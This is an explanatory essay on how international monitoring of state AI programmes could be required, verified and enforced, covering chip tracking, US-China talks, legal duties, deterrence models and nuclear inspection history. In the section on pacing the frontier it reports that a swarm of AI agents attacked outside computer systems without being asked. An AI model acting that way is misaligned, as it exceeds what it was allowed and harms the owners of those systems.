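# International monitoring of government AI development: how it could be required, verified and enforced

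## What international monitoring of government AI would be, and where it stands

International monitoring of government AI is a proposal for states to let outsiders watch how they develop advanced AI, including in their armed forces and intelligence services. The outsiders could be officials of another government or staff of an international organisation, roughly as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency watch nuclear material. Their work would let other states judge whether a government is keeping to rules it has accepted, such as a limit on the size of the AI systems it builds. As of December 2026, no such regime exists. Researchers have worked out parts of one in considerable technical detail, but diplomats have got only as far as a dialogue and a warning line.

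Strictly, monitoring means continually collecting information about a state's AI development, and verification means using that information to judge whether the state complies. The verifier is whoever does the checking, and the inspected state is the one being checked. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would be both. A "state programme" is any AI development that a government runs, funds or directs, whether civilian or military. Examples include a science ministry's own data centre, a model that an intelligence agency trains on secret data, and a system that a private laboratory builds under contract for an army.

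International monitoring of government AI differs from regulating AI companies at home mostly because a government has authority over the companies on its territory. It can demand documents, send auditors, fine a company that lies to them and, as a last resort, close the company down. Companies can also give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access like that of its own employees.

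Nobody has that kind of authority over a state, so inspectors can be present only with its consent. The state controls the site, the power supply and the staff they would want to question, and it can call nearly anything a military secret. A country could therefore enforce strict AI laws honestly against every company and still leave its rivals knowing nothing about what its army was building.

### Chips, compute and declarations

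Most proposals for monitoring start from hardware because it is harder to hide than a finished AI model. A model is a file, which a government can copy or hide while leaving little for other countries to detect. The machines that produce models are AI chips, processors specialised for AI work, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. These chips are expensive, come from a few factories, and in large numbers need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

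"Compute" means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation a task uses. The basic unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, so it relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the kind of arithmetic usually used to build models, so 10,000 of them running at full capacity would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under twelve days. Real projects take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would either ban training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or require a licence for it. A figure above which a rule applies, like this one, is called a compute threshold.

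Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts around the clock. Both figures are important in the debate over which data centres an outsider can find.

Training means building or changing a model. The chips process enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question, write a program or find a vehicle in a photograph. The same chips can do both. A verifier who has counted a state's chips knows how much the state could train, but not what it is training.

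The count would normally begin with a declaration, the state's formal statement of its chips, data centres and training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under monitoring this way, when a state joins the agreement. A declaration gives inspectors something definite to compare with what they find, though it proves nothing by itself.

### Three jobs for a verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and published their paper in July 2026. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. They derive three jobs from this principle.

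One goal of monitoring is to keep monitored chips within the rules, so that no monitored data centre violates the agreement. Proposed methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and rerunning parts of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. Where these leave doubt, the operator would switch the chips off and the verifier would confirm that they stay off.

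Another is to bring new chips under monitoring as factories produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and the parties could halt production if the tracking failed. Monitoring would be easier because the supply chain depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

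The remaining task is to find chips that a state already has but has not declared. The search succeeds only if the verifier finds every data centre above the threshold. If tracking of new chips works, the verifier needs to search only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime would fail first at finding hidden chips, and their reasoning is persuasive. The other two jobs concern chips that somebody already knows about, and both have a crude fallback, shutting down the data centre or the factory, which is impossible if nobody has found the site. On their reading of the evidence, outsiders can mostly detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to hide them, and the odds drop sharply below that size. If the owner does hide them, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled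 out". Detection also gets harder over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs. The threshold then has to come down, and smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Yet the eight proposals are mostly about chips already under monitoring.

The analysis assumes that each country carries out the three jobs at home, and does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It also sets aside law, commerce and sovereignty, and does not cover what happens after detection. A government can fill these gaps for private companies, but they are most of the problem for a military data centre. For instance, the fallback of cutting the power requires an operator willing to cut it, and at a military data centre the operator is the party under suspicion. The three jobs are a good list of what a verifier would have to achieve, but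 whether any state would let a verifier try is a political question, and there is little evidence on it.

### What governments have agreed

The main diplomatic talks are between Washington and Beijing. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In 2024, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation had followed. The first AI session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

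Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September made the arrangement more formal. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries agreed to a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House account is the same in substance, but the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" and announced that both leaders had agreed to the term. Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

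Neither commitment limits what the two governments may build or allows inspection of their programmes. The channel is also vaguely defined. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), although American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said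 analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

That may well be right, and a working channel would be worth having, but it would still rely on self-reporting. The government that suffers an incident decides whether to mention it, and the government that receives the message cannot check it. Some Chinese commentary has recognized this weakness. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the two sides to agree on which events they must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Such rules would make reporting an obligation rather than a voluntary act, and a verifier could check whether each side complied.

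US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set modest aims for the November round. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing models and to have a direct line for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting says both leaders favoured cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, an agreement about the use of weapons rather than the development of models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his remarks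 and said the leaders were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Outside the bilateral track, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's report that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, which an agreement on monitoring state programmes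 would have to bind.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such oversight would go well beyond an incident channel, but the Secretary-General cannot require it, and the states with the largest AI programmes would have to agree.

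### Who wants verification, and who objects

Much of the pressure for verification has come from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic and OpenAI called for verification tools in June 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

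Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

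Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. That seems right within a company. But the plan's global step involves authoritarian governments, and an evaluator who can report on Anthropic has no authority to inspect a Chinese military laboratory, or an American one. The global step needs its own inspectors, and governments need a reason to admit them.

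The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the September call. The White House was less supportive. When Amodei proposed legislation in November that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to protect themselves from competitors. Axios reported the exchange in December, in *AI leaders beg*. The charge has some force against licensing rules for companies, but much less against inspecting state programmes, where no firm stands to gain a protected market.

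Competition is a more serious objection. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. If one side slows down and the other only pretends to, the honest side loses. Amodei accepts the worry, and writes that refusing to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. But this is an objection to slowing down without verification, so it weakens as verification improves.

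The United States also objects to being placed under a global authority, and even perfect sensors would not remove that objection. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", in remarks that Stan quotes. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. It is unclear whether they would object equally if American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's sites and answered only to their own governments.

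China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of a "fair and reasonable" system of AI governance and is willing to keep talking to Washington, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report of 28 September. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). These statements sound friendlier to international monitoring than anything from Washington, and perhaps they are, but they contain no offer to declare chips or open data centres.

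## Why governments might be obliged to accept monitoring

Advocates of compulsory monitoring have to explain why a government should owe other states proof of how it develops AI. They appeal to harm across borders, the interests of people who have no vote in the country concerned, and reciprocity. A duty to develop AI carefully is different from a duty to prove it to outsiders, and most of the arguments have difficulty getting from the first to the second.

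### Harm across borders

International law already limits what a state may do on its own territory when the damage falls on others. In the classic case, the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that drifted from a smelter in British Columbia into the United States. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, later set out the rule in detail in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state, including those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Many researchers would describe advanced AI in roughly those terms.

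Suppose the articles applied to a defence ministry planning an unusually large training run. The state would have to assess the risk to other countries. If it found a significant risk, it would have to notify the states concerned, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply before authorising the run. A state that had received no notice but had reasonable grounds to suspect such a risk could demand an explanation, and then consultations. If the two states could not agree within six months on how to settle the dispute, either could insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, with one member from each side and a neutral chair.

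The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) is a surprisingly good template for AI, but a military programme could easily escape it. Article 14 allows a state to withhold information vital to its national security, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares what it can. The articles also cover only harm that comes about through an activity's "physical consequences". An AI system that helped somebody release a pathogen might qualify, while one that upset the military balance probably would not. The fact-finding commission has no right to enter a site, and the parties need only consider its findings in good faith. According to the annotated text, states at risk have a right to take part in managing the risk but no right to veto the activity. States have never turned the articles into a treaty,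 so the articles bind them only where they reflect customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

The underlying duty to prevent harm is better established. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate from greenhouse gases, and that they owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The standard is due diligence, so a state must take proper care but does not guarantee the result. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists factors that determine how much care is required, including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the severity of the possible harm. A government with its own AI programme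 should face a high standard on most of these factors, since it controls the machines and can stop the work. The argument is weakest on knowledge, because nobody has evidence about the odds of an AI catastrophe comparable to the decades of measurements that climate scientists could offer the court.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to avoid this problem with the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm may be irreversible. They argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that could threaten human survival. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope. The principle is also difficult to apply to rivals, because a government that fears losing an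 AI race may regard falling behind as the irreversible harm, which would make precaution a reason to develop AI faster.

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which a government could fulfil in complete secrecy. The reason for also requiring a government to prove that it is regulating is that victims of AI harm may be unable to get compensation afterwards. Victims of ordinary pollution can usually see the damage, trace it and claim compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that the law on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm remains underdeveloped. A large enough disaster would also leave nobody able to pay. Neighbouring countries' only real protection is to know beforehand whether the government is taking care. That is a good reason to create a duty of proof by treaty, but it doesn't show that one already exists.

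### People without a vote

Democratic theorists such as Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas hold that members of the public should have a say in decisions that affect them. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to citizens whose loans or university places depend on an AI system. The principle is harder to meet across borders. If an American or Chinese programme lost control of a dangerous system, people in Kenya and Brazil would also suffer, even though they cannot vote in either country.

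Their governments have little influence either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in the international discussion of AI governance. It suggests that the best argument for including them may be effectiveness rather than fairness, because bad actors can move to places the rules do not reach.

An obvious objection is that the principle would justify too much. American interest rates affect Kenyans, yet nobody concludes that Kenya may audit the Federal Reserve. A defender has to reply that a risk of mass death differs from a more expensive loan. That is surely right, but the argument then depends mainly on the severity of the harm, which makes it close to the argument about cross-border harm. The principle does add a reason to share the results with everyone affected. If American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's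 data centres and reported only to their own governments, the two governments might reassure each other and tell everyone else nothing.

It is less clear what would satisfy the principle. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the right criteria for democratic legitimacy as an open question, and says democratic procedures will probably look different globally than they do within countries. Publishing an inspectorate's main findings would be a modest start.

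### Reciprocity

The argument from reciprocity is simpler because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the danger or on disputed customary law. A state that demands assurance from its rival should give the same assurance in return. If the United States thinks that a Chinese military programme is dangerous enough to justify inspection, it has already accepted most of the argument for inspecting its own programme.

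Governments also have a practical reason to accept monitoring. Each side fears being the only one to slow down, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that this fear may stop states from limiting their own AI. A government's claim that its own programme is under democratic control and its rival's is not may be true, but it cannot reassure a rival that has no way to check it.

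Reciprocity obliges a government to accept monitoring only if it asks others to accept it. A government can avoid the duty by making no such request and relying on its spies, so reciprocity cannot get monitoring started. Once a government asks, though, reciprocity constrains the terms and makes one-sided inspection between comparable powers very hard to defend.

### What "mandatory" can mean

If inspectors normally need a state's consent, "mandatory" monitoring needs explaining.

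A treaty can oblige a government to accept monitoring. States are free not to join, but those that do must let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, so inspectors who are refused entry to a building don't have to prove that it contains anything prohibited. However, arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw after giving notice, which weakens the obligation.

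A group of states could also make monitoring a condition of receiving something valuable, such as membership of an organisation, a supply of AI chips or access to a market. Acceptance would be formally voluntary, but a country that cannot make advanced chips may feel it has little choice. The United States already restricts exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use their chips could replace some of the sweeping bans. Such conditions put much less pressure on states that control the supply than on states that need to buy.

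A binding decision of the UN Security Council comes closest to compelling a government to accept monitoring. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Resolution 687 (1991) required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material usable in nuclear weapons, and to accept inspections on its territory. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and calls on states to report their progress to a committee. But the Council has never imposed inspections on all states. It could not impose them on the United States or China, the states that matter most for AI, because both are permanent members and can veto any such resolution.

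Monitoring could therefore become mandatory in a fairly strong sense for small and medium-sized countries, but the two largest AI powers could be bound only by their own agreement.

### How existing AI law leaves state programmes out

So far, governments have exempted military and national security AI from regulation rather than accept monitoring of it. *Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law in force, excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act also exempts research and development before release.

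The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, and a company that offers one in the EU must evaluate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. An army that trained a model with as much compute solely for its own use would have none of these obligations.

Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion may matter less in practice than on paper. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI without industry, and the Act still covers a system that the police also use. The exclusion may also conflict with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. These limits could help people whom a border agency screens with AI, but they do little for a foreign government that wants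 to know what AI systems an army is training. The Act covers neither purely military systems nor an army's use of a system that a company built for civilians.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies excluding military AI on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for it. But the main international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also excludes national defence. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding treaty on AI's risks. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect international law. The convention also excludes systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On everything else, parties report periodically on their own conduct, and the convention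 does not provide for inspectors.

The European Commission (2025) noted, when it proposed that the EU join the convention, that the convention excludes defence because the Council of Europe's statute puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The negotiators may therefore never have had the chance to decide whether military AI was too sensitive for a treaty. Still, European law refers military AI to international law, and the convention does not cover it.

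### A two-state example

If the strongest states can be bound only by their own choice, whether they accept monitoring depends largely on whether it is in their interest. In a simple model of this problem, two states each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell of the table lists State A's payoff first.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
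| State A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this prisoner's dilemma between AI companies and between countries.

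If a verifier detects secret racing, the honest state starts racing too, and both get 1. If the probability of detection is p, a state that cheats on an honest partner can expect 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 − 3p. It would get 3 by complying, so complying is best if p is at least 1/3.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 10, because a secret lead would bring lasting dominance. The expected value of cheating is then 10 − 9p, and p must be at least 7/9, or about 78%. The verifier's equipment may be the same in both cases. The threshold is higher only because the government believes a lead is worth more, and sensors cannot measure that belief.

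In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) solves a fuller game with the same structure. The payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for racing alone, 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. But it would give little protection against a catastrophe if a state cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged its chances, since that state would still escape detection about 68% of the time.

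Gan also considers the timing and cost of detection, which is useful only if it comes before the cheat catches up with the leader. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had paused, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started after a year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The longer the pause lasts, the harder the verifier has to look to find the programme in time, and eventually the cost exceeds what either country gains from cooperating.

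With Gan's baseline numbers, the agreement lasts about 19 months, or 11 if the honest side needs two months to restart its own programme. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, but if the cost doubles, no agreement is worth having. By Gan's formula, holding a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

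The dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and did not estimate them. The mechanism is more believable. If chips accumulate during a pause, the same monitoring deters less each year, which suggests that an agreement should limit the growth of computing capacity as well as its use. Cheating is harder to deter between closely matched rivals, because if two countries pause at the same level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's model, no amount of monitoring deters this unless the cheater needs a sizeable lead to gain a decisive advantage.

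Both models assume that the verifier never accuses an honest state of cheating. In the simple example, a one-in-ten chance that a false alarm restarts the race lowers the value of complying to 2.8 and raises the required detection probability from a third to 40%. The models also assume that a state caught cheating loses its whole head start. If it keeps enough of the lead that its payoff is 2 instead of 1, the required probability rises from a third to a half. Neither model includes the money a state may spend on inspection or the secrets it may lose. They also leave out a third state that can race while the other two hold back, and a government that openly withdraws once it is ready to race ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats such a sudden exit as a central danger and argues that the most stable agreement is the one in which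 the first to defect gains least.

### Why a leader might refuse

The example also assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but a state that expects to win may prefer to race. If the leading state values an open race at 5, even certain detection will not make it comply, because being caught only leads back to the race it wanted.

Daley (2026) makes this objection in *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". If a large lead in AI brings a durable advantage, the country behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to take part. The politics of September 2026 broadly fit this argument. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that Beijing was as reluctant as Trump and that its foreign ministry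 dismissed the American executives' call for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

One reply is that the leader has misjudged the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that even the winner does worse than if every state held back. In the two-state example, racing alone might then be worth 2 instead of 4, and each state would prefer to hold back as long as it thought the other at least 50% likely to do the same. The paper calls this a trust dilemma and concludes that even far from perfect verification could work, since it would only have to establish enough initial trust.

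This argument is fair, but it depends entirely on how dangerous the race is, and on leaders believing that it is dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, before counting the risk of disaster, two players who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each and two who always play safe earn 59. Without that risk, racing is better for both players. Mutual racing becomes the worse outcome only when the accumulated risk of disaster passes about 13%. Two governments could therefore agree on every other fact about AI and still disagree about monitoring because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. Leicht and Singer think China's view of the risk may change if its own companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

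Daley suggests getting around the problem by asking less of the leader. Under "reciprocal warning", each side would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. The leader would keep its lead but could no longer surprise its rival. Daley thinks both sides could plausibly agree to this if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly and if the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. This seems to be the form of monitoring a leading state is most likely to accept, though it would not limit what either side could train. A government confident of a permanent lead would still refuse.

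### Sovereignty and unequal burdens

Many governments would object on principle that letting foreign officials inspect their military laboratories infringes their sovereignty. The usual reply is that accepting a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty, but this is much weaker when a state joined because it could not otherwise buy chips. A better reply is that other states have sovereignty too. The International Law Commission's articles recognise a state's sovereignty over its territory and resources, but also state that its freedom to carry on activities there "is not unlimited". If a government were completely free to run a programme that could devastate other countries, those countries would have very little sovereignty of their own. This argument weakens the claim that a state's AI programme concerns no one else, but it does not oblige any state to admit inspectors.

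A related complaint is that the burden would fall on the wrong states. Export conditions put pressure on countries that import chips, and Security Council decisions on countries without a veto, so the strongest forms of compulsion would reach almost every government except those with the largest AI programmes. Countries that remember the nuclear bargain, in which five powers kept their weapons and the rest accepted inspections, will be wary of such an arrangement.

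A resolution on the environment beyond national borders by the Institut de Droit International (2025), a society of international lawyers, makes the standard of care in due diligence depend on the degree of risk and on each state's capabilities and resources. By that reasoning, the countries with the most chips should face the strictest checks, and a country with one modest data centre might owe only a short declaration. A compute threshold has a similar effect, because it exempts small programmes without naming any country. A regime that monitored weak states first and promised to include strong ones later would be hard to call fair.

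### The power of the monitor

A verifier that could monitor every large data centre would be powerful. It would know who was training what, and if it could also switch chips off, whoever controlled it could cripple a rival's economy or armed forces. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, warn that without restraint it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit it to very large uses of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

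Some governments will reasonably regard such guardrails as promises that a future majority could break. The danger grows with the monitor's powers. A body that only counted chips and reported discrepancies could do far less harm by abusing its powers than one that held an off-switch. The arguments from harm, from the voteless and from reciprocity support only the right to know, so an off-switch would need a separate justification. If governments refused all monitoring, power would still be concentrated, because a few of them would still own the largest programmes, and outsiders would know less about those programmes.

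## What nuclear, chemical and missile inspections have shown

Governments have let foreign inspectors into reactors, missile factories and chemical plants for decades, and most proposals for monitoring AI borrow from that experience. Inspectors have a fairly good record of checking what a government has admitted to having, but a much worse record of finding what it has hidden.

### The Baruch Plan

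The first plan for international control of atomic energy grew out of a report that rejected inspection as the main safeguard. In January 1946, a US government committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to study the problem. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they describe trying to find a way to make inspection work, then giving up. They concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security".

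Several of the consultants' reasons could also apply to AI. Work on atomic power and work on bombs were "identical, or nearly identical" through much of the process, so inspectors could not easily tell them apart. The science was also changing fast, and inspectors could not search effectively for a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary police work. They also expected friction, because every visit by foreign officials would call a country's good faith into question.

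*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium, run the reactors that produce plutonium and do its own research. This would make an inspector's job much easier, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation whatever its owner intended. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, the inspector would have to find out what the ore was for. The report calls the opening of an unauthorised mine a "red light". A similar rule for AI would forbid undeclared data centres above a certain size, and an inspector who found one would not have to show what its chips had been used to train.

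Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add "immediate and certain" punishment that no veto in the Security Council could block. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and then discuss how to check compliance. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls existed. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report on the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet veto stopped the plan in the Security Council.

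Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only inside the Security Council system. The American offer also favoured the United States, which could go on making bombs for an unspecified time after the new authority started work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes from this episode that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A freeze on AI training that left one country with most of the world's chips would invite the same reaction.

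### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963, the Western and Soviet blocs negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the difficulty, because a seismograph could not always tell one from an earthquake. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both blocs agreed in 1958 that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

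The United States at first wanted 20 visits a year, intending to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that Washington had cut its demand from ten or more to seven within weeks early that year. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Daley observes that neither government's number came from a seismologist. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept.

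Technical exchanges were going well at the nuclear test ban talks in January 1963. The Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, and the two delegations exchanged data on background noise at proposed sites, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings. Moscow still ended the talks after ten sessions. The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, the one kind that seemed to require inspectors on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing there routinely.

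Both sides had motives unrelated to seismology. President Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government whose AI programme is worse than its rivals believe may refuse inspection for the same reason, even if it does not intend to cheat. The treaty also suggests that an AI agreement could go wrong if negotiators who cannot agree on access to military data centres leave them out and cover only the commercial ones.

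### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Operators measure their uranium and plutonium and report the totals. Inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If material is missing, the measured amount should be less than the recorded amount. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency took thirteen years to agree on a standard inspection agreement. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA.

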